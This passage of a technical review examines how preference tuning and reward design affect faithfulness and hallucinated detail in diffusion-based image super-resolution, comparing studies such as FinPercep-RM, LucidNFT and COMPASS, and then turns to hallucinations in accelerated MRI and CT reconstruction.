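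If the reward were independent of faithfulness and tuning only made some of the model's existing outputs more common, average faithfulness should not change. A near-zero rank correlation among four candidates does not guarantee full independence, and the candidates came from different photographs than the test images. Still, a drop of 1.8 dB suggests that training did more than make some existing outputs more common. The DPO loss also falls when the model gets worse at denoising the loser. If losers tend to be softer than winners, training may push the model towards images sharper than any of the original candidates, and neither the pairs nor the loss would reflect the drop in faithfulness. A developer therefore cannot establish that a reward is safe just by checking that its winners are as faithful as its losers.

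The Faithful reward had less consistent effects. On RealSR, it improved every full-reference metric in the table. On 100 artificially degraded DIV2K images, it raised PSNR from 18.69 to 19.63, but LPIPS, DISTS, TOPIQ-FR and AFINE-FR all got slightly worse. The model may have learned mainly to produce smoother pictures on those images, which raises PSNR without necessarily making the content more accurate.

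The Hybrid reward barely changed PSNR, which fell from 22.72 to 22.64, but the other full-reference metrics worsened and MUSIQ rose nearly as much as under the Aesthetic reward. The model therefore became less faithful even though full-reference metrics had half the weight in the reward, and PSNR alone would not have revealed this.

Algarni and Ju ran no human study and did not count false details. They acknowledge that the Aesthetic version may hallucinate, and they recommend the Faithful version for documents, scientific work, and pictures where text or a person's identity matters.

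### The same mixed reward on two models

Wu and colleagues applied their mix of full-reference and no-reference metrics on a larger scale. They tuned a diffusion model with 0.8 billion parameters and a related type of model with 12 billion. Each model made 64 restorations of each of 30,000 photographs, or 1.92 million images.

They selected pairs differently for the two models. For the smaller one, they used 32 candidates per input and paired each of the best eight with each of the worst eight. For the larger one, they took only the best four and the worst four from all 64 candidates. The smaller model's training could collapse when they used very few winners and losers, whereas the larger model learned well from a few strongly contrasting pairs. The loss gave more weight to pairs with a larger difference in reward and to inputs whose candidates varied more in reward.

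After 1,000 training steps, the results on RealSR were:

| Metric | 0.8 billion, untuned | 0.8 billion, tuned | 12 billion, untuned | 12 billion, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR (higher is better) | 23.61 | 22.49 | 23.58 | 23.49 |
| LPIPS (lower is better) | 0.415 | 0.405 | 0.400 | 0.402 |
| TOPIQ-FR (higher is better) | 0.476 | 0.466 | 0.482 | 0.487 |
| AFINE-FR (lower is better) | −0.658 | −0.333 | −0.592 | −0.610 |
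| MUSIQ (higher is better) | 70.4 | 73.2 | 69.6 | 72.8 |
| NIMA (higher is better) | 4.99 | 5.23 | 4.98 | 5.07 |

The reward included LPIPS, TOPIQ-FR, AFINE-FR and MUSIQ, but not PSNR or NIMA. In the smaller model, two of the three full-reference metrics got worse even though training rewarded improvement in all three. Because the reward is an average, gains in the no-reference metrics could outweigh these losses.

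The larger model gained about as much in MUSIQ, while PSNR fell by only 0.1 dB and the three full-reference metrics hardly moved. Higher quality scores therefore don't always require a noticeable loss of closeness to the original. The models differed in the same way on artificially degraded photographs, where PSNR fell by 1.0 dB in the smaller model and did not fall in the larger one. The two models also differ in architecture, earlier training and the selection of pairs, so these results don't establish that larger models lose less fidelity from preference tuning. The smaller model's loss of PSNR also doesn't establish that it hallucinated more, because PSNR and the GPT-4o scores diverged for SeeSR.

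Tuning also made repeated restorations of the same input more alike in quality. Across ten outputs per input, the standard deviation of MUSIQ fell from 1.79 to 0.81 in the smaller model and from 2.15 to 0.93 in the larger one. The theory of penalized rewards predicts this kind of narrowing, but these figures measure only the spread of scores, not of content. If the content narrows too, users will find it harder to spot uncertain details by comparing outputs. For example, a tuned model might restore a licence plate with the same digit every time, where the untuned model varied it, without being any more accurate.

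Wu and colleagues ran a user study in which they showed people a degraded input with the tuned and untuned outputs, and asked which output was the best high-quality version of it. Ten participants judged 20 scenes for each model. They chose the tuned output in 67.5% of comparisons for the smaller model and 69.5% for the larger one. They did not see the original, so they could not recognize a false detail that fitted the input. They preferred the smaller model's tuned outputs despite their lower PSNR and worse AFINE-FR, but this preference does not show whether tuning increased false detail, reduced it, or left it unchanged.

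### Reward hacking and the choice of training method

Some rewards make images worse even by other measures of visual quality, so viewers lose accuracy without getting a more attractive image. When *FinPercep-RM* (2025) used only CLIP-IQA as the reward, the CLIP-IQA score rose but most other perceptual quality metrics clearly deteriorated. *OARS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports severe reward hacking when training directly on no-reference metrics, with lower fidelity and too much generated detail.

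Experiments that remove one term at a time support the same conclusion. When Song and colleagues dropped LPIPS from their reward, low-level fidelity fell significantly and details departed further from the degraded input, although the output still roughly matched the input's meaning. When they dropped the no-reference quality term instead, the results became blurry. *OracleZoom* (2026), which enlarges a picture in repeated steps, reached its highest quality score without a training term called the prior loss. That version also hallucinated more, filling surfaces with repetitive patterns that scored well but contradicted the previous, less enlarged view.

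The training method also matters, even with a fixed reward. Zhao and colleagues first trained an image-editing model for super-resolution, then tuned it with a reward that combines fidelity and gain in quality. They compared two ways of doing the tuning:

| Model on RealSR | PSNR (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | MUSIQ (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super-resolution model before tuning | 22.71 | 0.310 | 68.6 |
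| Tuned directly | 21.31 | 0.333 | 70.6 |
| Tuned through the original editing model | 22.36 | 0.310 | 71.4 |

For the last row, they computed the weight changes on the editing model before super-resolution training, then added those changes to the super-resolution model. PSNR fell by 0.35 dB with this method and by 1.4 dB with direct tuning, which also gave a lower MUSIQ score. Achieving that quality therefore did not require most of the PSNR loss seen under direct tuning. The losses that Algarni and Ju measured may likewise depend partly on their use of DPO with only four candidates per input.

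Training was also short in all three main studies, at 200, 500 and 1,000 steps. Longer training usually moves a model further from its starting point, so a product tuned for much longer could show larger effects, harmful or beneficial, than these experiments found.

### False content that looks right

GPT-4o is given the original, so it can in principle detect a plausible error such as the rubber duck that became a parrot. But its instructions define hallucination as new content that differs significantly from the original, and tell it not to penalize a lack of detail. If a model replaces a scar with plain skin, GPT-4o may rate the result as acceptable. Small changes in texture lower the score by only a point or two. If tuning erases unusual features, the score could therefore stay high or even improve. *Hallucination Score* acknowledges that its method can reduce only visibly implausible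 hallucinations and that plausible ones may remain.

The candidates used for tuning may also rarely differ in what they plausibly depict. Zhao and colleagues criticize the method of Wu and colleagues for this, arguing that restorations that differ only in their starting noise often vary in little more than random texture. If all 64 candidates show the same wrong object, the model cannot learn to avoid it from any pair. And if candidates rarely differ in a digit or a face, these experiments provide little evidence of how tuning would choose between different versions of one.

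This is harder to study because the test images are ordinary photographs, in which few details have a single checkable answer. Wu and colleagues show two exceptions. Their untuned larger model put nine spots on two dice that had six, and the tuned version restored the six. Their untuned smaller model badly distorted a letter "m", which the tuned version made legible and close to the original. Tuning removed both errors, but nine spots on a die and a mangled letter look wrong even without the original. Wu and colleagues do not report how often tuning turned a correct digit or letter into a different, equally well-formed one.

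## Rewards designed to check faithfulness

Tuning corrected the dice and the letter "m", two errors that a viewer could spot without seeing the original. To discourage more plausible errors, a reward needs to be based on more than an overall impression of the image. Researchers have tried judging small regions separately, comparing each output with its degraded input, and keeping the true original in the training objective. In theory, preference tuning could reduce hallucination if the judges are well informed. If it does, the reduction should appear in these methods.

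### Local errors in good-looking images

Cai and colleagues argue that DPO on whole-image preferences can make restorations worse, because the loss also makes any hallucinated patch in the preferred image more probable. Regional rankings from their ten professionals let training favour the windows from one candidate and the face from another. They also use descriptions of hallucinated content as negative prompts, which steer a diffusion model away from the content they describe. Ranking by region locates errors more precisely, but it still depends on someone noticing them.

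*FinPercep-RM* addresses the same problem with a reward model. It shows that CLIP-IQA gave similarly high scores to an image and to a copy with subtle local distortions, although people rated the copy much lower. A restoration model tuned on such a score can add these distortions with almost no drop in score. In the paper's examples, the tuned outputs had local artefacts and an unrealistic, painterly look.

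The replacement predicts a defect map as well as a score. Each pixel of the map has a value between 0 and 1 for the likelihood and severity of a defect there. To get training data, the researchers degraded clean photographs, restored them with several diffusion models, and pasted parts of the restorations back into the originals:

$$x_{\text{mix}} = M \odot \hat{x} + (1 - M) \odot x.$$

Here $x$ is the original, $\hat{x}$ is the restoration, $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and the mask $M$ is 1 inside the pasted region and 0 elsewhere. The masks either have random shapes or follow the outlines of objects. The resulting dataset, FGR-30k, has 30,000 mixed images in which the location of every generated patch is known. The correct map for each image combines pixel differences from the original with differences in DINO features.

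The reward model weights its image features by the predicted map before computing the overall score, so a local defect can change that score. Training also requires the original to score higher than the mixed image, and the mixed image higher than the full restoration. This more sensitive reward made tuning unstable, so the researchers began with plain CLIP-IQA and moved to more detailed versions of the reward model in three stages of 10,000 steps each.

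They compared the two rewards on three super-resolution models. For one of them, DiT4SR, the results on RealSR were:

| Reward | LPIPS (lower is better) | MUSIQ (higher is better) | CLIP-IQA (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned DiT4SR) | 0.319 | 68.1 | 0.550 |
| CLIP-IQA | 0.332 | 66.8 | 0.596 |
| *FinPercep-RM* | 0.302 | 70.9 | 0.598 |

LPIPS improved with the new reward and worsened with CLIP-IQA for all three models, on both test sets that have originals. The new reward does not compare outputs with originals during tuning, so LPIPS is a reasonably independent check of closeness to the originals. It is a weaker check for hallucination because it barely correlated with the hallucination ratings that Ryou and colleagues collected.

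CLIP-IQA failed as a reward with each of three tuning methods. On another test set, RealLQ250, untuned DiT4SR scored 4.36 on LIQE, a no-reference metric. With CLIP-IQA as the reward, the score fell to between 4.06 and 4.23 under DPO, GRPO and a form of reward backpropagation. With the new reward, all three methods raised the score to between 4.39 and 4.57.

*FinPercep-RM* also removed parts of the design one at a time. The full version reached a MUSIQ score of 73.5 on RealLQ250. The score fell to 72.3 when the map no longer fed into the overall score, to 72.1 without the DINO differences, and to 72.0 without the staged training. These tests used only no-reference metrics, so they show which parts help apparent quality but not which parts help faithfulness.

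During tuning, the reward model receives only the output. It was trained on maps that marked every difference from the original, including plausible ones, but without the original it can detect only signs that a region was generated. A restored parrot with no such signs would get a clean map even if the object in the scene was a rubber duck. The *FinPercep-RM* supplement warns that the method may still produce plausible details that do not exist.

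### Comparing the output with the degraded input

A reward model that also receives the degraded input can check whether the restored output agrees with it. Song and colleagues trained one on the rankings described earlier, starting from the vision-language model Qwen3-VL. The reward model writes out the problems it finds in an output, then scores it. Because restorations of one input often differ only in small areas, the model also scores crops of the main objects and averages all the scores, weighted by area.

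On 200 test sets, this model matched the annotators' preferences 85.0% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another (84.7%). LPIPS matched them 62.5% of the time and MUSIQ 60.9%. This model still matched them 80.2% of the time when half the candidates in each set came from two restoration models not used in its training.

Removing the crops lowered agreement by only 1.4 percentage points on the first test and 2.1 on the second. Weighting by area may be part of the reason. A crop of 64 by 64 pixels covers 1/64 of a 512 by 512 image, so if the whole image scores 5 and the crop scores 1, the final score is $(64 \times 5 + 1)/65 = 4.94$. A wrong face in a crowd could therefore have little effect on the final score, unless it also lowered the score for the whole image.

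Song and colleagues then used GRPO to tune the larger model from Wu and colleagues, starting from its untuned version. On RealSR, PSNR rose from 24.42 to 24.68, LPIPS improved from 0.338 to 0.320, and MUSIQ rose from 68.7 to 71.7. The version that Wu and colleagues had tuned with their own mixed reward scored 24.51, 0.326 and 72.4 on the same metrics. The version tuned with the degraded input in its reward was thus slightly closer to the originals. It scored worse on MUSIQ and CLIP-IQA but better on the four other no-reference metrics of apparent quality. The two versions differed in training method and data as well as in reward.

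When Song and colleagues removed the new score from their reward and kept only LPIPS and the quality term, MUSIQ rose further, to 73.5. They report that objects in the outputs became distorted and their structures twisted. Their evidence is a set of example images, but it matches the earlier experiments, in which a higher MUSIQ score often accompanied less faithful content.

Fei, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *LucidNFT*, built a score for faithfulness alone. The difficulty is that a good restoration should look very different from its blurred input while showing the same things. They took each photograph and made mildly, moderately and heavily degraded copies of it, then trained a network to give all the copies similar features. For contrast, they used photographs in which an AI tool had redrawn one area, and trained the network to keep the features of the original and the altered photograph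 apart. The score, called LucidConsistency, is

$$C(y, \hat{x}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, s\big(g(y), g(\hat{x})\big) + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} s\big(t_i(y), t_i(\hat{x})\big),$$

where $y$ is the degraded input, $\hat{x}$ is the output and $s$ measures similarity. The function $g$ gives the features of a whole image, and $t_i$ gives the features at the $i$-th of $N$ positions. The second half of the score is there to catch local changes that leave the overall picture intact.

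To check the score, five experts each saw a degraded photograph with four restorations and ranked the restorations by faithfulness to the input, ignoring sharpness and beauty. These came from eight models.

| Evaluator | Agreement with experts on pairs | Finds the most faithful of four | Finds the least faithful of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| LucidConsistency | 69.0% | 55.8% | 55.8% |
| Same network before this training | 64.3% | 46.5% | 30.2% |
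| CLIP-IQA | 39.1% | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| MUSIQ | 34.9% | 11.6% | 9.3% |
| UniPercept (no-reference) | 32.2% | 7.0% | 9.3% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 25% | 25% |

LucidConsistency did best but disagreed with the experts on almost a third of the pairs. The quality metrics did worse than guessing, so the output with the higher quality score was usually the one the experts found less faithful. Fei and colleagues suggest that this happens because weak models leave much of the blur in place and rarely rewrite the content, while strong models remove the blur and sometimes change what the picture shows. The experts also compared each output with the degraded input instead of the original, which may have favoured outputs that changed little. The comparison was between different models, so it does not show that raising one model's quality score makes it less faithful.

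MUSIQ agreed with 60.9% of preferences in Song and colleagues' test but only 34.9% in this one. The images, some of the models, and the question all differed. Song and colleagues had asked for natural-looking objects as well as agreement with the input, and a sharp picture can do well on the first criterion while failing on the second. A metric can therefore agree closely with such rankings without accurately detecting false content.

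A model can raise its consistency score by changing the input image very little. On DRealSR, DreamClear had the highest LucidConsistency score among nine models and tuned variants (0.961) but by far the lowest MUSIQ quality score (35.2). A developer therefore has to combine the consistency score with a reward for quality.

### Weighing faithfulness against quality

When two scores are added, the one that varies less between candidates can have almost no influence. Suppose three candidates have quality scores of 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, and consistency scores of 0.94, 0.93 and 0.92. The sums are 1.64, 1.68 and 1.72, so the best-looking and least consistent candidate wins. Fei and colleagues instead subtract the group average from each score and divide by the group's standard deviation before adding. The quality scores become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, the consistency scores become 1.22, 0 and −1.22, and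 the three candidates tie at 0.

They tuned LucidFlux, a super-resolution model with 14 billion parameters, for 600 steps and added the parts of their method one by one. The results on RealLQ250 were:

| Version | UniPercept (higher is better) | LucidConsistency (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned LucidFlux | 70.9 | 0.924 |
| Quality reward only | 71.5 | 0.926 |
| Consistency reward added | 71.2 | 0.934 |
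| Scores rescaled separately | 72.7 | 0.936 |
| Trained on real degraded photographs | 73.5 | 0.935 |

The consistency reward raised consistency by 0.008 and slightly lowered quality. Rescaling the scores separately then clearly improved quality and left consistency almost unchanged. The quality reward alone did not reduce consistency, which is a mild counterexample to the idea that any reward for appearance leads a model away from its input. But that reward also improved quality only a little, and a longer or stronger tuning run might have had a different effect.

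Fei and colleagues point out that LucidConsistency is not independent evidence of improved faithfulness, because they trained on it. Their experts ranked outputs of existing models but did not rank outputs from before and after tuning. The evidence that tuning improved faithfulness is therefore a score that they tuned the model to raise, together with example images in which text became more accurate.

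Zhao and colleagues designed a reward, COMPASS, in which the weight on faithfulness depends on the quality of the input:

$$R = F\,Q_{\text{in}} + F^{\,Q_{\text{in}}/7}\,\big(Q_{\text{out}} - Q_{\text{in}}\big).$$

$Q_{\text{in}}$ and $Q_{\text{out}}$ are quality scores for the input and the output, from 1 to 5. $F$ is a fidelity score from 0 to 1, defined as 1 minus the DISTS distance between the output and the original. The first term rewards the model for preserving what was already good in the input. The second rewards improvement, but gives a smaller reward when fidelity is low.

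If fidelity drops from 0.85 to 0.75, the gain in output quality needed to make up for the loss depends on the quality of the input. When the input scores 1.5 and the output scores 3, the output needs another 0.2 points. When the input scores 4 and the output scores 4.5, it needs another 0.51, which would put it past the top of the scale. Zhao and colleagues intend this, since badly damaged photographs need more reconstruction. But these photographs also give the least evidence about what was there, so the reward penalizes lost fidelity least where false content is most likely.

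$F$ can be calculated directly during training when the original image is available. Real low-quality photographs have no available original, so Zhao and colleagues trained a vision-language model to predict the fidelity and quality scores from the input and output. They applied twelve restoration methods to 2,400 images, 800 of which had originals and could provide fidelity labels. The quality labels came from other AI models, one of which was trained on the human comparisons in DiffIQA, so human preferences influenced this reward only indirectly.

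On SRIQA-Bench, where raters saw the original and were told to put fidelity first, COMPASS agreed with people's choices 83.1% of the time. An improved version of CLIP-IQA, which uses only the output, reached 79.5%. In a separate comparison of design choices, adding the fidelity score improved accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points, so fidelity contributed little to predicting which output people would choose.

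It contributed much more during tuning. Zhao and colleagues tuned the same model with the same procedure under several rewards and measured the results on RealSR:

| Reward | PSNR (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | DISTS (lower is better) | MUSIQ (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before tuning) | 22.71 | 0.310 | 0.220 | 68.6 |
| RALI (a quality model) | 20.83 | 0.378 | 0.247 | 71.0 |
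| Quality gain only | 21.38 | 0.344 | 0.241 | 71.8 |
| Quality gain, reduced when fidelity is low | 21.89 | 0.332 | 0.232 | 70.9 |
| Full COMPASS | 22.36 | 0.310 | 0.224 | 71.4 |

All four rewards led to similar MUSIQ scores, but PSNR fell by 1.9 dB with RALI and by only 0.35 dB with COMPASS. Most of the PSNR loss under the simpler rewards was therefore unnecessary for reaching that level of apparent quality. Zhao and colleagues also show severe artefacts in outputs from the model tuned on quality gain alone, even though its no-reference scores were among the highest.

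Full COMPASS still did not bring the model's outputs closer to the originals than they had been before tuning. DISTS, the basis of the fidelity term, became slightly worse on all three test sets with originals, while LPIPS stayed about the same on two and improved on the third. The fidelity term prevented damage that the quality term would otherwise have done. Like LPIPS, DISTS barely correlated with Ryou and colleagues' hallucination ratings, so these figures do not show how many false details the tuned model produced.

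Zhao and colleagues also tried HPSv2, a general model of human preferences among AI-generated pictures, as a reward. PSNR rose slightly, from 22.71 to 22.91, while MUSIQ hardly changed. A reward based on human preferences therefore doesn't have to make restorations less faithful to the original, but this one did little to make them look better.

### Keeping the original in the training objective

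Another approach is to combine the reward with ordinary supervised training, which pulls outputs towards the originals. Fan, Lu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Bird-SR* for photographs they degraded themselves. Their objective gives more weight to the difference from the original at early denoising steps, where the model sets the overall structure, and more weight to the reward for appearance at later steps, where it fills in fine detail.

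They also measure the reward relative to the original's own score, using the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi\big(r(x) - r(\hat{x})\big)\big],$$

where $r$ is the quality reward, $x$ is the original, $\hat{x}$ is the output and $\phi$ turns the difference into a loss. This is meant to stop a model from chasing scores that no real photograph has. Subtracting $r(x)$ is not enough to do so by itself, because it shifts the score of every output for that input by the same amount. The limit works only if $\phi$ flattens once the output scores as high as the original. Even then, an output can match the original's quality score while showing something else, which is why the supervised term is needed.

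For real photographs without originals, Fan and colleagues penalize the model when the DINO features of its output move away from those of a reference model's output. This can prevent tuning from adding new objects, but it can also preserve the reference model's mistakes. If the reference model has already turned part of a cloud into a seagull's wing, the penalty discourages the tuned model from turning it back. Such a constraint therefore limits both increases and decreases in $\delta$.

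The measured changes were small. For DiT4SR, LPIPS improved from 0.331 to 0.322 on RealSR and from 0.386 to 0.382 on DRealSR, where MUSIQ rose from 64.2 to 64.9. These figures suggest that the outputs gained some apparent quality without becoming less like the originals, but LPIPS does not count false details.

Xu and colleagues tie the output even more closely to the original image. They tuned AdaIR, a network that removes haze, rain, noise and blur and brightens dark images, on the 30% of its training images where it had performed worst. For each input, they generated four versions, selected the one with the highest reward, and trained the network to reduce that version's pixel differences from the original. They argue that reward optimization should add to supervised training instead of replacing it.

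AdaIR normally gives one output per input, so the tuning method adds small components that adjust how AdaIR separates coarse structure from fine detail and how strongly it mixes the results back in. These adjustments can vary the output only in limited ways, so the tuned model has much less room to invent objects than a diffusion model.

Average PSNR rose from 30.20 to 31.13 across the five tasks, and from 20.30 to 23.73 on five sets of real-world images that the model had not seen. PSNR is not an independent measure of faithfulness here, because it is part of the reward and closely related to the supervised loss. The result shows that reward-based tuning can bring a model's outputs much closer to the originals when both the reward and the loss favor this. It is weaker evidence about generative models tuned to look good, where looking good can conflict with faithfulness.

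### What the raters could check

Human studies can check outputs without reusing the reward. In the study described in the *FinPercep-RM* supplement, raters saw the degraded input beside two outputs and judged fidelity and realism separately. Song and colleagues also relied on human comparisons, because scoring the tuned model with the reward model used to tune it could have hidden reward hacking. Zhao and colleagues asked raters to give equal weight to perceptual quality and consistency with the input.

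| Study | Raters and test images | Question about faithfulness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FinPercep-RM* | 20 raters, 200 images | Which output better preserves identity and structure? | Raters chose tuned DiT4SR over untuned DiT4SR 76.8% of the time |
| Song and colleagues | 15 raters, 20 images | Combined with natural appearance | The tuned model won 72.7% of its comparisons, the untuned model 60.2% |
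| Zhao and colleagues | 27 raters, 12 images | Combined with perceptual quality | The tuned model got 47.6% of votes among four models, none of them the untuned version |

The first result is the most direct evidence here that tuning with a better reward can improve perceived faithfulness, because raters compared the same model before and after tuning and judged fidelity separately. They also preferred the tuned version for realism, by a similar margin of 78.9%, so they may have judged the more convincing picture to be the more faithful one, particularly where the input was too blurred to show which was closer to it. Raters in the studies by Song and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues gave one overall choice, so those results don't separate faithfulness from appearance.

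Raters and reward models that see only the degraded input still cannot reject false content that is consistent with that input, as the earlier analysis of such rewards showed.

LucidConsistency, for example, trains the network to separate each original from its redrawn copy, even after both are heavily degraded. If the degradation erases the redrawn area, the two degraded images become practically identical. The network may still distinguish the two sharp versions, but it cannot determine which of them the degraded image came from. The fidelity score in COMPASS has the same limit when no original is available. An output typical of the originals that fit the input will get a high predicted score even when the real scene was atypical.

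## Medical imaging: good-looking scans and correct diagnoses

Doctors often order a scan because something in the patient may be atypical, so a model that fills gaps with what is usual in other people can misrepresent the feature the doctor needs to see. Researchers can compare a restored image with a full scan of the same patient and see whether a tumour is still visible, which are checks that ordinary photographs do not allow. Where these studies describe training, the models learned from measured scans and were not tuned on radiologists' preferences. The evidence therefore concerns learned priors and image-quality targets, and applies to preference tuning only by inference.

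An MRI scanner measures spatial frequencies, the coarse and fine wave patterns that make up a picture, and a computer converts them into an image. The scanner collects these measurements line by line, so fourfold acceleration means collecting about a quarter of the lines. A low-dose CT scan uses less X-ray radiation, and a low-count PET scan records fewer signals from the radioactive tracer, so both produce noisier data. In each case, several different images fit the data. Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction*, describe how neural networks have replaced hand-written assumptions about images with assumptions learned from large collections of scans. Some of the best networks repeat a step of the form

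$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta_t H^{*}(Hx_t - y) + \mathrm{CNN}_t(x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the image after $t$ rounds, $y$ is the scan data, $H$ turns an image into such data and $H^{*}$ carries the mismatch back into the image. The number $\eta_t$ sets the size of the correction, and $\mathrm{CNN}_t$ is a neural network that removes noise and artefacts. The correction cannot change the null component, the part of the image that the scanner did not measure, so whatever appears there comes from the network.

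### False vessels in high-scoring brain scans

In 2020, researchers at Facebook AI Research and New York University ran the second fastMRI challenge, a public competition to reconstruct brain scans from a quarter or an eighth of the data. Another track also used a quarter of the data, but from scanners whose manufacturers were not represented in the training data. Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues (2021) report 19 submissions from eight groups in *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction*. They chose three finalists per track by SSIM, then asked six radiologists to rank them on six cases per track. The radiologists had the fully sampled scan as a reference and judged how well each reconstruction showed the pathology.

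At fourfold acceleration, the finalists had average SSIM scores between 0.959 and 0.964, where 1 is a perfect match. But one of them drew a false blood vessel, possibly because surgical staples had disturbed the signal. At eightfold acceleration, another finalist added a bright line that resembled a cleft filled with cerebrospinal fluid, and blurred the boundary of a mass. On an unfamiliar scanner, a third created a false vessel or sulcus (a groove in the brain's surface). Some models also turned an abnormality into a normal-looking structure.

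Muckley and colleagues call such features unacceptable and note that the images had high SSIM scores. Several radiologists also said that none of the images at eightfold acceleration or from the unfamiliar scanners would be acceptable.

SSIM was still useful for finding the best method overall. In 16 of the 18 cases, the radiologists ranked the finalist with the highest SSIM best. These cases are not independent, though, because one team, AIRS Medical, had the highest average SSIM in all three tracks. In the two tracks with familiar scanners, the second and third finalists differed by only 0.001 or 0.002 in SSIM, and the radiologists reversed their order. A metric can identify a clearly better method and still miss a false vessel that covers few pixels.

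All five finalist teams had trained their networks on SSIM or a closely related metric, so the metric worked much like a reward. The reference images contain noise in the empty air around the head, and SSIM penalizes a reconstruction that lacks it. One team set the air to almost zero and lost about 0.3 in SSIM. A team in the 2019 challenge had built a separate model to put the noise back. This is a small example of reward hacking, since invented noise in the air can raise the score but gives a radiologist no information about the patient.

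### Higher SSIM without better cancer detection

The challenge did not measure how false structures change diagnoses. In *Assessing deep learning reconstruction for faster prostate MRI*, van Lohuizen, Roest and colleagues (2024) approached this question with a separate neural network that looks for cancer. They used prostate scans from 1,535 patients and kept 306 patients for the final test. They removed data from each finished scan to imitate fourfold and eightfold acceleration, then converted the remaining data directly into an image, which they call naive reconstruction. They also passed that image through a U-Net, a common image-to-image network, which they had trained to maximize SSIM.

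The detection network was trained on fully sampled scans to find lesions that expert radiologists had outlined as likely to be clinically significant cancer. To score it, van Lohuizen and colleagues plotted the share of lesions found against the number of false alarms per patient and took the area under the curve between 0.1 and 2.5 false alarms. A perfect detector would score 2.4, the width of that range. The last column divides each score by 2.4 to give the average share of lesions found.

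| Scan | SSIM | Detection score | Average share of lesions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully sampled | 1 (reference) | 1.58 | 66% |
| Fourfold, naive | 0.68 | 1.29 | 54% |
| Fourfold, U-Net | 0.78 | 1.33 | 55% |
| Eightfold, naive | 0.51 | 0.95 | 40% |
| Eightfold, U-Net | 0.67 | 1.12 | 47% |

At fourfold acceleration, the U-Net raised SSIM by 0.10 but recovered only 0.04 of the 0.29 lost in detection performance. At eightfold, it recovered 0.17 of the 0.63 lost. Neither recovery was statistically significant (p = 0.37 and p = 0.067, respectively). Training on the image-quality target therefore produced images that scored much better but helped little, if at all, in finding cancer.

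However, detection was no worse with the U-Net than with the naive image from the same data. Most of the drop from 1.58 to 1.33 came with the missing measurements, and the study does not isolate hallucination's contribution. Van Lohuizen and colleagues show one case in which the U-Net's output led the detector to a lesion that was not in the full scan, and another in which the detector missed a lesion it had found in the full scan, but they do not count such cases.

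The main effect on individual patients was more false alarms. At the chosen operating point, the detector flagged 84% of patients with likely significant cancer on both the full and the fourfold scans. Its specificity fell from 75% to 54%, which means that false alarms would rise from 25 to 46 per 100 patients without such a lesion.

A detector trained only on full scans may also misread an unfamiliar texture that would not mislead a radiologist. Van Lohuizen and colleagues chose not to retrain it because radiologists do not retrain for each new technique either, and because a retrained detector might learn to treat hallucinations as normal. To test this choice, they had one radiologist compare full and accelerated scans in 30 cases, the 15 in which the detector's output had changed most and the 15 in which it had changed least. Agreement between radiologist and detector had a Cohen's kappa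 of 0.2 at fourfold acceleration (confidence interval −0.10 to 0.50) and 0.4 at eightfold (0.08 to 0.72). The fourfold interval includes 0, the value expected by chance, so the comparison gives little assurance that a radiologist would make the same mistakes as the detector on fourfold scans.

### Hallucination maps

A score for a whole scan does not show where the scan is wrong. The hallucination maps that Bhadra and colleagues devised do so pixel by pixel, separately for the measurement component and the null component. Write $\hat{x}_{\text{data}}$ for the estimate that one can compute stably from the data alone, without a prior. The two maps are

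$$m_{\text{meas}} = \hat{x}_{\text{meas}} - \hat{x}_{\text{data}}, \qquad m_{\text{null}} = \mathbf{1}[\hat{x}_{\text{null}} \neq 0] \odot (\hat{x}_{\text{null}} - x_{\text{null}}),$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, $x$ is the true image, and the subscripts mark their two components. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$, which multiplies the difference pixel by pixel, is 1 where the reconstruction put something into the null component and 0 elsewhere.

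Suppose a scanner measures only the sum of two pixels, which is 10, and the true values are 8 and 2. The data alone give 5 and 5, so the true null component is +3 and −3. A model that outputs 2 and 8 matches the measured sum, so its measurement map is zero, but its null map shows −6 and +6. A model that outputs 9 and 3 has the right difference but the wrong sum, so the error of +1 at each pixel appears in the measurement map instead. A model that outputs 5 and 5 has two empty maps, even though it has lost the real difference between the pixels. This is deliberate, because the null map is defined to show only what a prior has added. As a result, a lesion can fade into its surroundings without appearing on either map.

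The maps are hard to use even when the information they require is available. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* notes that the necessary matrix calculation can exceed a computer's memory, and that there is no general rule for how large a difference must be to count.

### Scanning for mismatched detail

The alternative in that paper, scanning Fourier ring correlation (sFRC), needs only the output and a full-quality reference image. It cuts both images into matching square patches and splits each patch into spatial frequencies. For each ring $q$ of similar frequencies, it computes the correlation

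$$\mathrm{FRC}(q) = \frac{\sum_{k \in q} F_1(k)\,F_2^{*}(k)}{\sqrt{\sum_{k \in q} |F_1(k)|^2 \;\sum_{k \in q} |F_2(k)|^2}},$$

where $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the Fourier transforms of the two patches and the star marks the complex conjugate. The value is 1 when the patterns in the two patches match and near 0 when they are unrelated. It usually falls as the detail gets finer. sFRC finds the frequency at which it drops below a set level, and flags the patch if this happens at too coarse a scale.

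The correlation level and the frequency limit both depend on the type of scan. For CT, the researchers used a correlation level of 0.5 and flagged patches that fell below it at or before 0.33 cycles per millimetre, about 32% of the highest frequency the pixels can represent. To find that limit, they consulted a medical officer and marked false plaque-like structures, indentations and distortions in five images. These examples gave a limit of 0.35, which they relaxed to 0.33. For MRI, they chose a level of 0.75 and a limit of 0.16 cycles per pixel because these settings reproduced most of a hallucination map for one brain scan.

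In the CT test, two generative networks enlarged images that the researchers had shrunk fourfold. The 188 test images all came from one patient, who had also provided the five marked images. The CT figures here are for images with a sharper texture than the networks' training images. In the MRI test, a U-Net trained on adult brains reconstructed four scans from a study of children with epilepsy.

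| Test and method | PSNR (higher is better) | Patches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CT, bicubic enlargement | 32.9 | 39.0% |
| CT, SRGAN | 33.7 | 6.5% |
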